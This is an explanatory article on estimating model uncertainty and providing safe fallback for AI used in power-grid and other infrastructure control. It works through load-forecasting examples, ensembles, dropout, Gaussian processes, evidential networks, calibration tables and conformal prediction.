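# Uncertainty estimation and safe fallback for AI in critical infrastructure

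## Learned models in infrastructure control and why they fail outside their training data

Critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems that provide a society's basic services, such as electricity, water, telecommunications and transport. Operators automated these systems long ago, mostly with rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some of the work is now done by learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data. A learned model tends to do well when conditions resemble those in that data. When conditions change, it still produces an answer, which may be wrong without looking unusual. Uncertainty estimation means measuring how far an answer can be trusted. Safe fallback means keeping a simpler or better-tested way of running the system ready, and switching to it in time.

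Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor or control a physical process, as distinct from office IT. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists industrial control systems, building management systems and fire control systems as examples. A mistake in OT can affect the physical process, for example by opening a valve.

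Much of this equipment runs control loops. In a water tank with a pump, for example, a sensor measures the level, a controller compares the reading with a target called the set-point, the pump speeds up or slows down, and the sensor measures again. The loop also has protective limits, which are values the process must not cross whatever the controller is doing. If the water reaches the overflow mark, a separate switch cuts the pump. A learned model can predict tomorrow's demand so that staff can choose a sensible set-point, flag a sensor whose readings look odd, advise the operator, or run the pump itself.

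### What learned models do today

Forecasting is the most established use of learned models in infrastructure control. ISO New England, which runs the power grid of six US states, has used neural networks to predict electricity demand (load) for more than 20 years, according to *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* by its chief technologist, Zheng (2025). The forecasts extend up to seven days ahead, with a target error of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% in summer. Operators are also adopting newer and larger networks. Hydro-Québec began using deep neural networks to forecast load in October 2023, after five years of research, Verdict reported.

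Anomaly detection is also in regular use, for very different purposes. CISA describes models that scan data from supervisory systems for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. The Texas grid operator ERCOT also runs an automated detector, but it looks for spikes and separations in market prices, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

ISO New England has built a tool that estimates each transmission line's probability of failing in the forecast weather and warns control-room staff about those likely to fail. Zheng is more reserved about generative AI because he sees unsolved problems with cyber security and trustworthiness. Language models in this field are mostly still in trials and demonstrations. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes the California grid operator's pilot of a language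 model for planned maintenance requests, and *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a US national laboratory's tool for handling control-room alarms.

Direct control is the hardest use to confirm. According to a CISA guide, some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or holding a process in a known safe state. The guide names no plant where this happens, and it advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Forecasting is routine, while learned controllers that move equipment on their own still look rare, based on what operators and agencies describe in public rather than a count of installations.

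A forecast affects power stations even when it doesn't control them directly, because people use it to decide which ones to run. The grid operator PJM serves more than 65 million people in the eastern United States. During a cold spell in January 2026, it had to decide by 9 a.m. on a Friday which gas plants would run until the following Tuesday morning, according to its *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). An inaccurate forecast on Friday would leave too few or too many plants running on Tuesday.

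### Distribution shift and two kinds of uncertainty

Distribution shift is a change between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it now operates. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those in the training data. A morning at −20 °C is an out-of-distribution input for a forecasting model trained only on mild winters. The slow spread of electric heating across a region is a distribution shift, and it can make forecasts badly wrong even if no single day looks unusual.

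Two kinds of uncertainty matter here, and their remedies differ. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more relevant data could reduce. Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Business*, illustrate it with a classifier trained on thousands of pictures of cats and dogs. When shown a camel, the classifier will confidently answer "cat" or "dog" because it has no other answers. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. Their standard example is a coin flip, where a thousand more flips would not help predict the next one.

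A little notation makes the difference exact. Write the load as *y = f(x) + ε*, where *x* stands for the inputs (temperature, hour, day of the week), *f* for the true relation between inputs and average load, and *ε* for the scatter around it. The model has only an estimate *g* of the true relation. Its error is then

*y − g(x) = [f(x) − g(x)] + ε*

The bracketed term is the part due to ignorance, and *ε* is noise. More data from the relevant region of *x* brings *g* closer to *f* and shrinks the bracketed term, but does not change *ε*.

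### A mild-winter forecaster meets a cold spell

*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) gives the typical winter peak in electricity demand in Texas as 57 gigawatts (GW) and the actual peak in February 2021 as 69 GW. Before then, 67 GW had counted as an extreme winter peak. Suppose a utility trains a load forecaster on several mild winters with peaks near 57 GW, and a severe cold spell then pushes demand to 69 GW. If the model predicts 62 GW for the coldest morning, its forecast is 7 GW too low.

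Noise accounts for roughly 1 GW of the 7 GW miss. In mild weather the model's errors had a standard deviation of about 1 GW, roughly the size of error that ISO New England aims for, because people get up at different times, clouds pass and some factories start early. Another ten mild winters of data would not reduce this scatter, but scatter of this size hardly ever produces a 7 GW miss. Most of the remaining 6 GW or so came from a gap in the training data, which included no mornings when heat pumps fell back on electric resistance heating and ran without a break. The model therefore had no data on how steeply demand rises in deep cold. A few severe winters in the training set would have reduced this part of the error a good deal. The split is an estimate, because demand may also scatter more in deep cold than in mild weather, and one morning of data is too little to determine by how much.

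The forecaster's stated confidence can stay the same even when conditions fall outside its training data. A common method is to collect the model's past errors and draw a band around the forecast wide enough to have contained 90% of them. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 GW, the band extends about 1.6 GW on either side, so the 62 GW forecast for the terrible morning comes with a range of 60.4 to 63.6 GW. The band is as narrow as on any other day because all the past errors came from mild days. A network trained to output its own error band has the same weakness, because it also learned the width from mild weather.

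Some methods, including classical linear regression, do widen the band as an input moves away from the training data. But linear regression does so on the assumption that the straight line continues. Verbeke and colleagues give a made-up example in which spending on luxury goods rises with income and then flattens at around €150,000 a year. With no training data above that income, neither the prediction nor the band around it reflects the flattening. Demand in deep cold steepens instead, and a linear model trained only on milder weather would miss that change too.

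Measurements suggest that load-forecasting models can become less reliable in extreme weather, though not always. Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, checked how often actual load fell inside 90% intervals. For an LSTM, a widely used neural network for time series, the share dropped to 67.2% in cold snaps and 64.7% in heatwaves, so the intervals missed about one time in three instead of one in ten. The preprint contains garbled passages, and its figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) lists an LSTM whose error on Texas data rose from 2.20% overall to 4.30% in extreme events. A transformer, a newer type of network, did no worse in extremes (1.30%, against 1.41% overall), although under a different definition of extreme.

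Forecast errors in real storms are harder to explain than the one in the example. On 23 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, PJM forecast a peak load of about 127,000 megawatts (MW), but the actual peak was 136,010 MW, so the forecast was 6.6% too low. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes a suite of models trained on three years of history, which is consistent with their having too few severe winters in the training data. But it was also the Friday before Christmas, and holidays increase the models' error. Staff had already raised the forecast by hand from 124,600 MW. While preparing the next day's forecast, they saw load running below the prediction and attributed this to a holiday effect that they expected to last, but by evening load had far exceeded the prediction. The error of about 9,000 MW therefore cannot be attributed cleanly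 to gaps in the training data.

In January 2026, the error was in the opposite direction: PJM's load forecast was too high. PJM predicted 147 GW for the morning of 27 January, above its winter record of 144 GW, but load stayed under 140 GW throughout the storm, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026), the company that monitors PJM's market. The main cause was an error in the weather forecast used as input. PJM reports that effective temperatures that day were 6 °F warmer than forecast five days earlier, so even a load model that was perfectly accurate in extreme cold would have predicted too much load.

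Closed schools and government offices added to the error, and they show that the line between noise and ignorance can shift. PJM must publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools tend to announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., so the closures are effectively random when the forecast is made. If the information arrived earlier and in a usable format, a model could learn the effect of closures, and part of what had looked like noise would turn out to be ignorance. Verbeke and colleagues make the general point that the distinction depends on context and on which variables the model has. Operators need to decide which remedy to pay for, and more winters of training data would not have reduced the error caused by a wrong temperature.

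### What sets infrastructure apart

Many learned models fail on unfamiliar inputs. These failures are harder to manage in infrastructure, partly because the service has to continue. A program that sorts photographs can decline to label a blurred one, but a grid operator with no forecast still has to schedule power stations for the morning. A model that can decline to answer therefore also needs a fallback, and CISA asks owners to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control.

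Dangerous states are also rare in the data, because operators work hard to avoid them and extreme weather is uncommon. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) starts from the premise that normal patterns dominate the record, so a model fitted to the whole record mostly learns those. The US research institute EPRI says in its *Load Forecasting Initiative* that modern methods are accurate on average but tend to struggle in events like the December 2022 storm. Average error hides this problem. PJM's hourly forecast error averaged 1.73% in January 2026, a month that included a storm (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). An expert quoted by S&P Global called the average "wholly inappropriate" as a yardstick, because the size of the misses is what matters. That criticism is right for safety but too harsh for daily scheduling, where small errors cost money every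 hour.

Infrastructure lasts for decades and changes piecemeal, so a model may also have to work with equipment much older than itself and with loads that did not exist when its training data ended. PJM says that rooftop solar panels, data centres and new kinds of appliance alter the relation between temperature and demand, and it retrains its models as needed. A three-year window of training data reflects recent changes but contains only about three winters, and quite possibly no severe one. A longer window includes earlier cold spells, but also more data from before the grid changed.

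Finally, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that infrastructures depend on one another so closely, often through electricity and communications, that a small initial AI failure can spread far beyond its origin. The December 2022 storm shows how such a failure could spread, although AI did not cause that one. Cold cut gas production in the Appalachian region by close to 10 billion cubic feet, against an assumed 2 to 3 billion, and PJM thinks this probably explains some of its power-station outages. At 6:30 a.m. on 23 December, PJM was sending emergency power to its neighbour, the Tennessee Valley Authority, which had run short. Soon after 4 p.m., PJM was cutting exports that it had no firm obligation to deliver, because its own plants were failing. A forecast that is 6% low uses up reserves that neighbours may also be counting on.

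At present, a person often catches the problem. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, the older of Hydro-Québec's two legacy forecasting models predicted the usual drop in load, which did not happen, and an operator had to step in, Verdict reported. The intervention worked because the operator was watching and knew how the load should behave.

A protective chain for a learned controller has four steps. The control software first estimates how uncertain the model is about its current input, for example by comparing an ensemble of separately trained networks. Second, it detects when operating conditions have moved away from the training data. Third, it switches to a simpler or better-verified policy while that policy can still keep the system safe. Finally, it hands over to human operators the decisions that no automatic policy should make, a form of oversight that EU law already provides for in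 high-risk systems.

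## Estimating how much a model does not know

The error band of the forecaster trained on mild winters did not widen on the coldest morning. To widen the band for the right inputs, engineers need to estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty for each new input before the outcome is known. Most methods do this by producing several plausible predictions for the same input and measuring how much they differ.

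### A distribution over predictions

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a transmission line will overload in the next hour. The training data may have contained thousands of similar hours, half of which ended in an overload, or it may have contained none, in which case 0.5 is little more than a default. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) attributes this ambiguity to the use of a single probability distribution, which cannot separate noise from lack of knowledge.

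A second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over the predictions themselves, can in principle separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the outcome. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.5 for a given hour. If the data include thousands of similar hours, nearly all of the distribution lies close to 0.5, but if they include none, it spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), a critique of current methods, uses this idea as a common framework for Bayesian networks, ensembles and evidential networks, which all build a second-order distribution in some way. Engineers read the spread of that distribution as epistemic uncertainty.

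For yes-or-no outcomes the usual yardstick is entropy, measured in bits. If *p* is the probability of an overload, the entropy is

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

This equals 1 bit at *p* = 0.5, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Now take *M* models that give probabilities *p₁* to *p_M*, with average *p̄*. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, and it splits into two parts:

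*H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ) + MI*

The first part, the mean entropy of the individual models, is the aleatoric estimate. The remainder, the mutual information (*MI*), is the epistemic estimate. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome that would come from knowing the model's true parameters. If all the models agree, knowing those parameters would not reduce the uncertainty, so *MI* is zero.

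Four models of the same line show how the split behaves.

| Overload probabilities from the four models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average is 0.5 in both of the first two cases, so an operator who sees only the average cannot tell them apart. When all four models give 0.5, the outcome looks like a coin toss and it is sensible to hold reserves. When two give 0.99 and two give 0.01, at least two are badly wrong, and someone should inspect the line before acting on any of the predictions.

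Four answers of 0.99 are reassuring if the state is familiar. If a storm has just taken out two neighbouring lines and the training data contains no such state, the four models may all extrapolate in the same way. The epistemic estimate is still 0, but it may be wrong. The formula uses only the models' outputs, so it gives the same result whether they agree because of relevant training data or because they all lack it.

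For a quantity such as load, the same split uses variances. Each model *i* gives a mean *μᵢ* and a noise variance *σᵢ²*, and

*total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ*

Suppose four networks forecast 58, 60, 64 and 66 GW for the cold morning, each with a noise standard deviation of 1 GW. Their average is 62 GW, the same as the single model's forecast. The noise variance is 1 and the variance of the four forecasts is 10, so the total variance is 11 and the standard deviation is about 3.3 GW. If the errors are roughly normal, the 90% band grows from 1.6 GW on either side to about 5.5 GW. The wider band would warn the control room, but its upper end of 67.5 GW is still below the 69 GW that demand reached.

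### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each run produces a somewhat different fit. At run time, the software passes the current input through every network, averages the outputs to get the forecast, and computes the mutual information or the variance of the means to measure how much the outputs differ. Where training data are plentiful, the outputs are close together because all the networks were fitted to the same points. Away from the training data, the outputs often differ more because no data constrain them. But training does not force them to differ there, so four networks can all output 0.99 for an unfamiliar state.

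The computation needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to the number of networks. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, consider this impractical for large models and real-time use. It matters little for an hourly load forecast, since ten small networks finish long before anyone needs the result, but more for a learned controller that has to respond within milliseconds on modest hardware.

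A small ensemble can be enough. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and found that skill levelled off at about 10 to 20 networks. Their study also tests whether disagreement rises when conditions change. The data came from a climate model simulation of the years 1850 to 2100, with strong warming in the later decades. The networks used three months of data on ocean temperatures, ocean heat and wind to predict which of four phases the Pacific would be in for each of the next 24 months. One ensemble was trained only on data from 1850 to 1949, another on data up to 2024, and a third on data up to 2098.

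Disagreement changed much as an estimate of ignorance should. In familiar conditions, it was lower for the ensembles with more training data. From about 2040, it rose in all three ensembles as their forecasts got worse, and it rose much more in the two whose training data stopped before the warming.

The size of the rise in disagreement did not predict the size of the errors. Disagreement rose by similar amounts whatever phase the Pacific was in at the start of the forecast, but accuracy fell most for forecasts that started in the cool phase, La Niña. McAfee and Barnes attribute this to their measure of disagreement, which is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the possible outcomes. This variance equals the amount by which averaging the forecasts improves on the members' average Brier score, a squared error for probabilities that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). If the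 line overloads, the two models at 0.99 and the two at 0.01 have an average score of 0.98, while their averaged forecast scores 0.50. The difference of 0.48 is the variance. If all four models are at 0.99 and the line does not overload, each scores 1.96, but averaging gains nothing and the measure is 0.

A second limit, which matters for grids, is that disagreement cannot reveal a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the inputs stay within their usual range. As electric heating spreads, for example, every network in the ensemble keeps predicting the load of ten years ago. The climate shift was also gradual and simulated, so the result does not show how quickly disagreement would rise after a sudden fault.

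### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network does not depend on just a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and pass the same input through the network many times, for example 50. Each pass uses a different subset of units and gives a slightly different output. Engineers then use the mean and spread of the 50 outputs as they would use an ensemble's. This needs only one training run and one stored network, although 50 passes take about 50 times as much computation as one.

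The weakness is that the spread depends heavily on a setting that the engineer chooses. Suppose the last layer adds up terms *wᵢhᵢ*, where *hᵢ* is the output of a unit and *wᵢ* its weight. Dropout removes each term with probability *p* and scales up the remaining ones to compensate. The variance this produces in the output is

*p/(1 − p) × Σ(wᵢhᵢ)²*

For the same weights, a dropout rate of 0.5 gives nine times the variance of a rate of 0.1. The number of training examples does not appear in the expression for the variance. It can affect the variance only through the weights, so the variance is not guaranteed to shrink as data accumulate.

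Different methods can also give very different estimates of how much the same network does not know. Jain and Bates compared Monte Carlo dropout with an approximation that estimates how predictions would change if the training examples had different weights. On images of handwritten digits, the two estimates were correlated, but those from dropout were about ten times larger. Jain and Bates suspect that the approximation gave low estimates because it starts from a single trained model and so misses the randomness of training. An alarm threshold that suits one method could therefore be useless for the other.

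### Gaussian processes and distance-aware networks

A Gaussian process bases its uncertainty on how far a new input lies from the training inputs. The engineer first chooses a kernel *k(x, x′)*, a function that sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs should be correlated. Nearby inputs get a high value and distant ones a low value. For a new input *x\**, the epistemic variance is then

*v(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

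Here *K* holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and *k* holds those between the new input and each training input. *σ²* is the noise variance and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before seeing any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The second term shrinks far from all the training inputs, so the band widens there without a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

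How soon the uncertainty band widens depends on the kernel's length scale, the distance over which correlation dies away. Suppose the only training example is a day at −5 °C with almost no noise, the new input is a day at −20 °C, and the uncertainty before any data is 5 GW. With a common bell-shaped kernel and a length scale of 5 °C, the uncertainty at −20 °C stays at almost 5 GW. With a length scale of 30 °C, it drops to about 2.4 GW. If engineers fit the length scale to mild winters, when demand changes smoothly with temperature, they may well get a long one and a band that is too narrow in deep cold. The observed loads affect the uncertainty formula only through the fitted settings. The formula accounts for how far −20 °C is from the training data, but not for demand rising more steeply as the temperature falls.

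Exact Gaussian processes also need rapidly increasing memory and computation as the data grows. Three years of hourly data give 26,280 training points, so *K* has about 690 million entries and takes up about 5.5 gigabytes. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of points, so ten times as much data requires a thousand times as much computation. Approximations that use a smaller set of representative points reduce these demands. Gaussian processes therefore suit small problems with few inputs, such as a single pump or a building's heating plant, better than a whole grid with thousands of measurements.

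Distance-aware networks are designed to keep this behaviour with less computation. A neural network turns the input into internal features, and a final layer then measures how far those features lie from the training data. In one design, the spectral-normalised Gaussian process, the final layer is an approximate Gaussian process. In another, the final layer measures the distance from the features to the centre of each class. A single pass through the network gives both the prediction and the uncertainty.

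This works only if the features preserve distance. An ordinary network might map mornings at −5 °C and −20 °C to nearly the same features, because the difference didn't help it fit data from mild winters. The final layer would then treat the −20 °C morning as familiar. To prevent this, designers constrain how much each layer can shrink or stretch distances. Manchingal and colleagues cite evidence that one common form of these constraints does not effectively improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

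Distance from the training data is only a proxy for error, even when it is measured accurately. Jiménez and colleagues accept that predictions tend to be less reliable far from the training data, but point out that distance does not account for systematic error. A model can be wrong about an input near its training data if a protective device trips there, yet still be right about a distant input that follows a simple law. Related detectors use feature distance only to flag changed conditions, without attaching an error band to it.

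### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs the second-order distribution directly. For the line overload, it would produce two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, which define a distribution over the overload probability with mean *a/(a + b)*. They work roughly like counts of evidence for and against an overload. If both are 50, the distribution is concentrated around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, whereas if both are 1, it is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

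Evidential networks are attractive for their speed. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) emphasises that they need only one forward pass, while Bayesian networks need repeated sampling. However, Manchingal and colleagues list high running times among the weaknesses of evidential methods, so buyers should time an implementation on their own hardware. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many authors claim state-of-the-art results for evidential networks in detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

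Whether they measure ignorance at all is in serious doubt. The training data record whether the line overloaded. They contain no examples of the correct amount of uncertainty about the probability, so training has no target for the spread. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the usual loss functions then reward false certainty. The reason is easy to see with squared error. Let *θ* be the uncertain probability, *θ̄* its mean, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Then

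*E[(θ − y)²] = (θ̄ − y)² + Var(θ)*

Any spread in *θ* adds to the loss, whatever the data, so training pushes the spread towards zero. In the coin-tossing example that Bengs and colleagues use, the output that minimizes such a loss puts all its weight on the observed share of heads, however few tosses there were, so three heads in four tosses produce the same complete certainty as 3,000 in 4,000.

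Developers usually counter this with a penalty that pulls the output back towards an even spread. The penalty has a weight, *λ*, which the developer sets. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out where this leads for a wide class of evidential methods. If the true overload probability is *p*, training drives the two outputs towards

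*a = 1 + p/λ* and *b = 1 + (1 − p)/λ*

The number of training examples appears in neither formula. With *p* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.01, both outputs approach 51 and the standard deviation is about 0.05. With *λ* = 0.1, the outputs approach 6 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The developer's choice of *λ* therefore determines the reported epistemic uncertainty, and collecting more data does not reduce it. This result describes an ideal training run, but experiments by Shen and colleagues on real data agreed with it. As the training sets grew, accuracy improved but the estimate of epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

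Shen and colleagues also say that the proofs in the 2022 paper contain an error, because they give the entropy of a point mass as zero when it should be minus infinity. The criticism still holds, because they reach a broader version of the same conclusion with a different argument. They explain the good benchmark results by saying that evidential networks work much like an existing type of out-of-distribution detector, which learns to score familiar inputs high and others low. An operator could still use an evidential network as an alarm that needs little compute, but should not read its output as the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove.

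As a remedy, Shen and colleagues train several models on random subsets of the data and then teach one evidential network to reproduce their spread. This performed best or nearly best in their image tests. It again requires training many models, though only one has to run in service. McAfee and Barnes, reviewing earlier work, caution that a single network taught to imitate an ensemble in this way has difficulty reproducing the rise in uncertainty away from the training data, which a monitor needs. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) reports that evidential models match the accuracy of ordinary networks only on relatively simple problems, because a flaw in their training keeps them from learning from all the examples. It proposes a modified training objective.

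### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Deep ensembles have had a better reputation, but until recently it was unclear what the disagreement among their members estimates. A model's predictions can vary with both the sample of training data and the random seed. All members of a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects only the difference in seeds.

Jain and Bates measured how much epistemic uncertainty a deep ensemble misses by varying only the random seeds. They trained an ensemble on each of several reweighted versions of each training set, then split the total epistemic estimate into a part from the seeds and a part from the data. They prove that this total approaches the Bayesian mutual information as data accumulate, if the model is correctly specified. Across four classification tasks, the data part averaged between 0.21 and 0.55 times the seed part.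 An ordinary deep ensemble's estimate averaged between 0.83 and 0.94 times the seed part and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order. Dividing these averages suggests that a deep ensemble captures roughly 54% to 78% of the total. The share was lowest for skin-lesion images, with 900 training examples, and highest for a standard set of 50,000 photographs.

Jiménez and colleagues agree that ensembles capture only the seed part, but they consider the consequences more serious. They generated artificial data from a known curve, so they could draw new datasets at will, and trained 200 models, using 10 seeds for each of 20 datasets. They used the spread of these models as the reference. A deep ensemble of 10 networks underestimated it, and so did every other method they tried, including ensembles trained on resampled data.

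The two groups disagree about systematic error, which statisticians call bias. Jain and Bates assume that some setting of the model's parameters describes the world correctly, though they concede that this can be doubtful for deep networks. Jiménez and colleagues count bias as part of epistemic uncertainty, and comparing models cannot reveal a bias they all share. The second view seems safer for infrastructure. The example of four networks agreeing on 0.99 after a storm is a case of shared bias, and Jain and Bates ran their tests on photographs, skin lesions and news articles without deliberately changing the conditions.

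The same caution applies to Jain and Bates's practical advice. Because most of the uncertainty they estimated came from the random seeds, they suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce it more than collecting more data would. That is reasonable when new inputs resemble the training data, but a utility with no severe winter in its records would gain little from training another twenty networks on mild ones.

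### Separating ignorance from noise in practice

Several researchers doubt that current methods can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues cite work in which estimates of the two were so highly correlated that they carried much the same information. They also cite work in which the epistemic estimate collapsed as Bayesian networks grew larger.

They also show how bias can pass for noise. Their artificial curve had a stretch with almost no noise but a shape that was hard to learn. The ensemble fitted that stretch badly, reported substantial aleatoric uncertainty there, and reported little epistemic uncertainty. The mechanism follows from the split of the error into *f(x) − g(x)* and *ε*. A network that learns its noise level from its own errors learns the average of

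*(y − g(x))² = [f(x) − g(x)]² + σ²*

and attributes all of it to noise. Suppose a load forecaster is consistently 3 GW too low on the few cold mornings in its training set, where the real noise has a standard deviation of 1 GW. The learned variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so the model reports noise of about 3.2 GW. Engineers would conclude that more data or a better model could not help, when most of the error is the kind that they could remove.

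The climate experiment gives a partial answer. When McAfee and Barnes tested their ensembles on the warmer decades, the epistemic estimate rose for forecasts at every range. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the aleatoric estimate fell slightly even though the forecasts had become worse, so only the epistemic estimate correctly indicated the loss of accuracy. The two estimates were moderately correlated at short range, but the relation reversed at long range, so they can carry different information.

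Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, object to defining aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, because a new kind of measurement can lower it. Earlier notice of school closures would have done so for PJM. In their procedure, the software compares the two estimates when a prediction is too uncertain. If the epistemic estimate is larger, it requests more training examples. If the aleatoric estimate is larger, it requests another type of data, such as a laboratory test to add to a patient's medical record. An operator could use the same logic to choose between buying historical data and installing a sensor. But if bias were counted as noise, the utility would buy a sensor when it needed a better model.

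Manchingal and colleagues would have the model output a range of probabilities, such as "between 0.2 and 0.9", instead of a single second-order distribution. A range can express ignorance without spreading belief over every value in between. They report that such models beat ensembles and Bayesian networks on standard image benchmarks, but they developed several of the winning methods themselves, so independent tests would carry more weight. Comparisons are also difficult because researchers report mutual information for some methods and variance for others, as Manchingal (2025) observes in *Epistemic Deep Learning*.

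Jiménez and colleagues advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound. A large spread is a good reason for caution, but a small one does not show that the model is safe to follow. They also recommend using more than one method and checking for bias separately, either on data held back from training or with the help of domain experts. For a load forecaster, that could mean holding back the coldest week on record and checking whether the model's uncertainty band contains the actual load. A utility with only one such week would have to choose between using it for this check and using it for training. Conformal prediction, which sets error bands from past errors, does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

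### Language-model advisers

Language models that advise control-room staff need a different check, because their output is text. A common one is to submit the same question several times, with random word choice switched on, and count how many answers agree. If five runs produce five different switching sequences, staff should not rely on any of them. Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the answers come from one set of weights. The test shows how strongly this model favours an answer, but not what a model with other training data would have produced. If the training text contained an outdated rating for a line, or the question failed to mention that a breaker was out of service, ten runs could all give the same wrong answer. Asking several models helps only as far as their training data differ, and much of that text probably overlaps.

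Researchers are trying to build better uncertainty estimates into the models themselves. Manchingal adapted the language model Llama 2 so that it can assign belief to a set of possible next words without dividing it among them, and tested it on general question-answering datasets, which differ greatly from the questions that arise in a control room. Until such methods are shown to work on operational questions, checks that do not depend on the language model are safer. Staff can look up the rating in the equipment database and run the proposed switching sequence through a power-flow calculation, which uses the laws of physics to compute the load on each line.

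## Setting thresholds with known error rates

Engineers turn an uncertainty score into a threshold by comparing past scores or errors with what happened, then choosing the point at which mistakes become too frequent or too expensive. Operators need this threshold because they cannot judge whether to follow a forecast from a score alone, such as an ensemble spread of 3.2 GW or a mutual information of 0.92 bits. Two methods can also give scores that differ tenfold for the same network.

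### Calibration and reliability tables

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives many hours a 20% chance of a line overload, about 20% of those hours should have one. Engineers check this with a reliability table. They run the model on data it did not train on, sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, and compare each bin's average predicted probability with the share of its hours in which the line overloaded. Here is a made-up table for 1,000 hours.

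| Stated probability | Hours | Average stated probability | Overloads | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 800 | 0.02 | 16 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 120 | 0.25 | 36 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 30 | 0.96 | 21 | 0.70 |

This model is accurate at low probabilities and overconfident at high ones, where staff should read 0.96 as roughly 0.70. The top row contains only 30 hours, so its observed share has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. The line overloaded in 103 of the 1,000 hours, so a model that output 10.3% every hour would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose when to act.

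### Split conformal prediction

For a quantity such as load, conformal prediction uses past errors to build a band with a stated coverage rate, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside the band. The split version works as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Run it on *n* calibration examples that it did not train on, and record the size of each error.
3. Choose a target error rate *α*, sort the errors, and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
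4. Use that error as the half-width of the band around every new forecast.

With 99 past errors and a 10% target, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.7 GW, a forecast of 62 GW gets a band from 60.3 to 63.7 GW.

The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. When the new error is ranked together with the 99 calibration errors, it is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It falls inside the band exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the probability of coverage is 90%. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality or the distribution of its errors, though a bad model gets a wide band.

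The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that a utility might have drawn. With 99 calibration errors, the coverage from a single set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a real band might cover 87% or 93%. Stricter targets also need more data. A target miss rate of 1% already requires using the largest of the 99 errors, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 errors.

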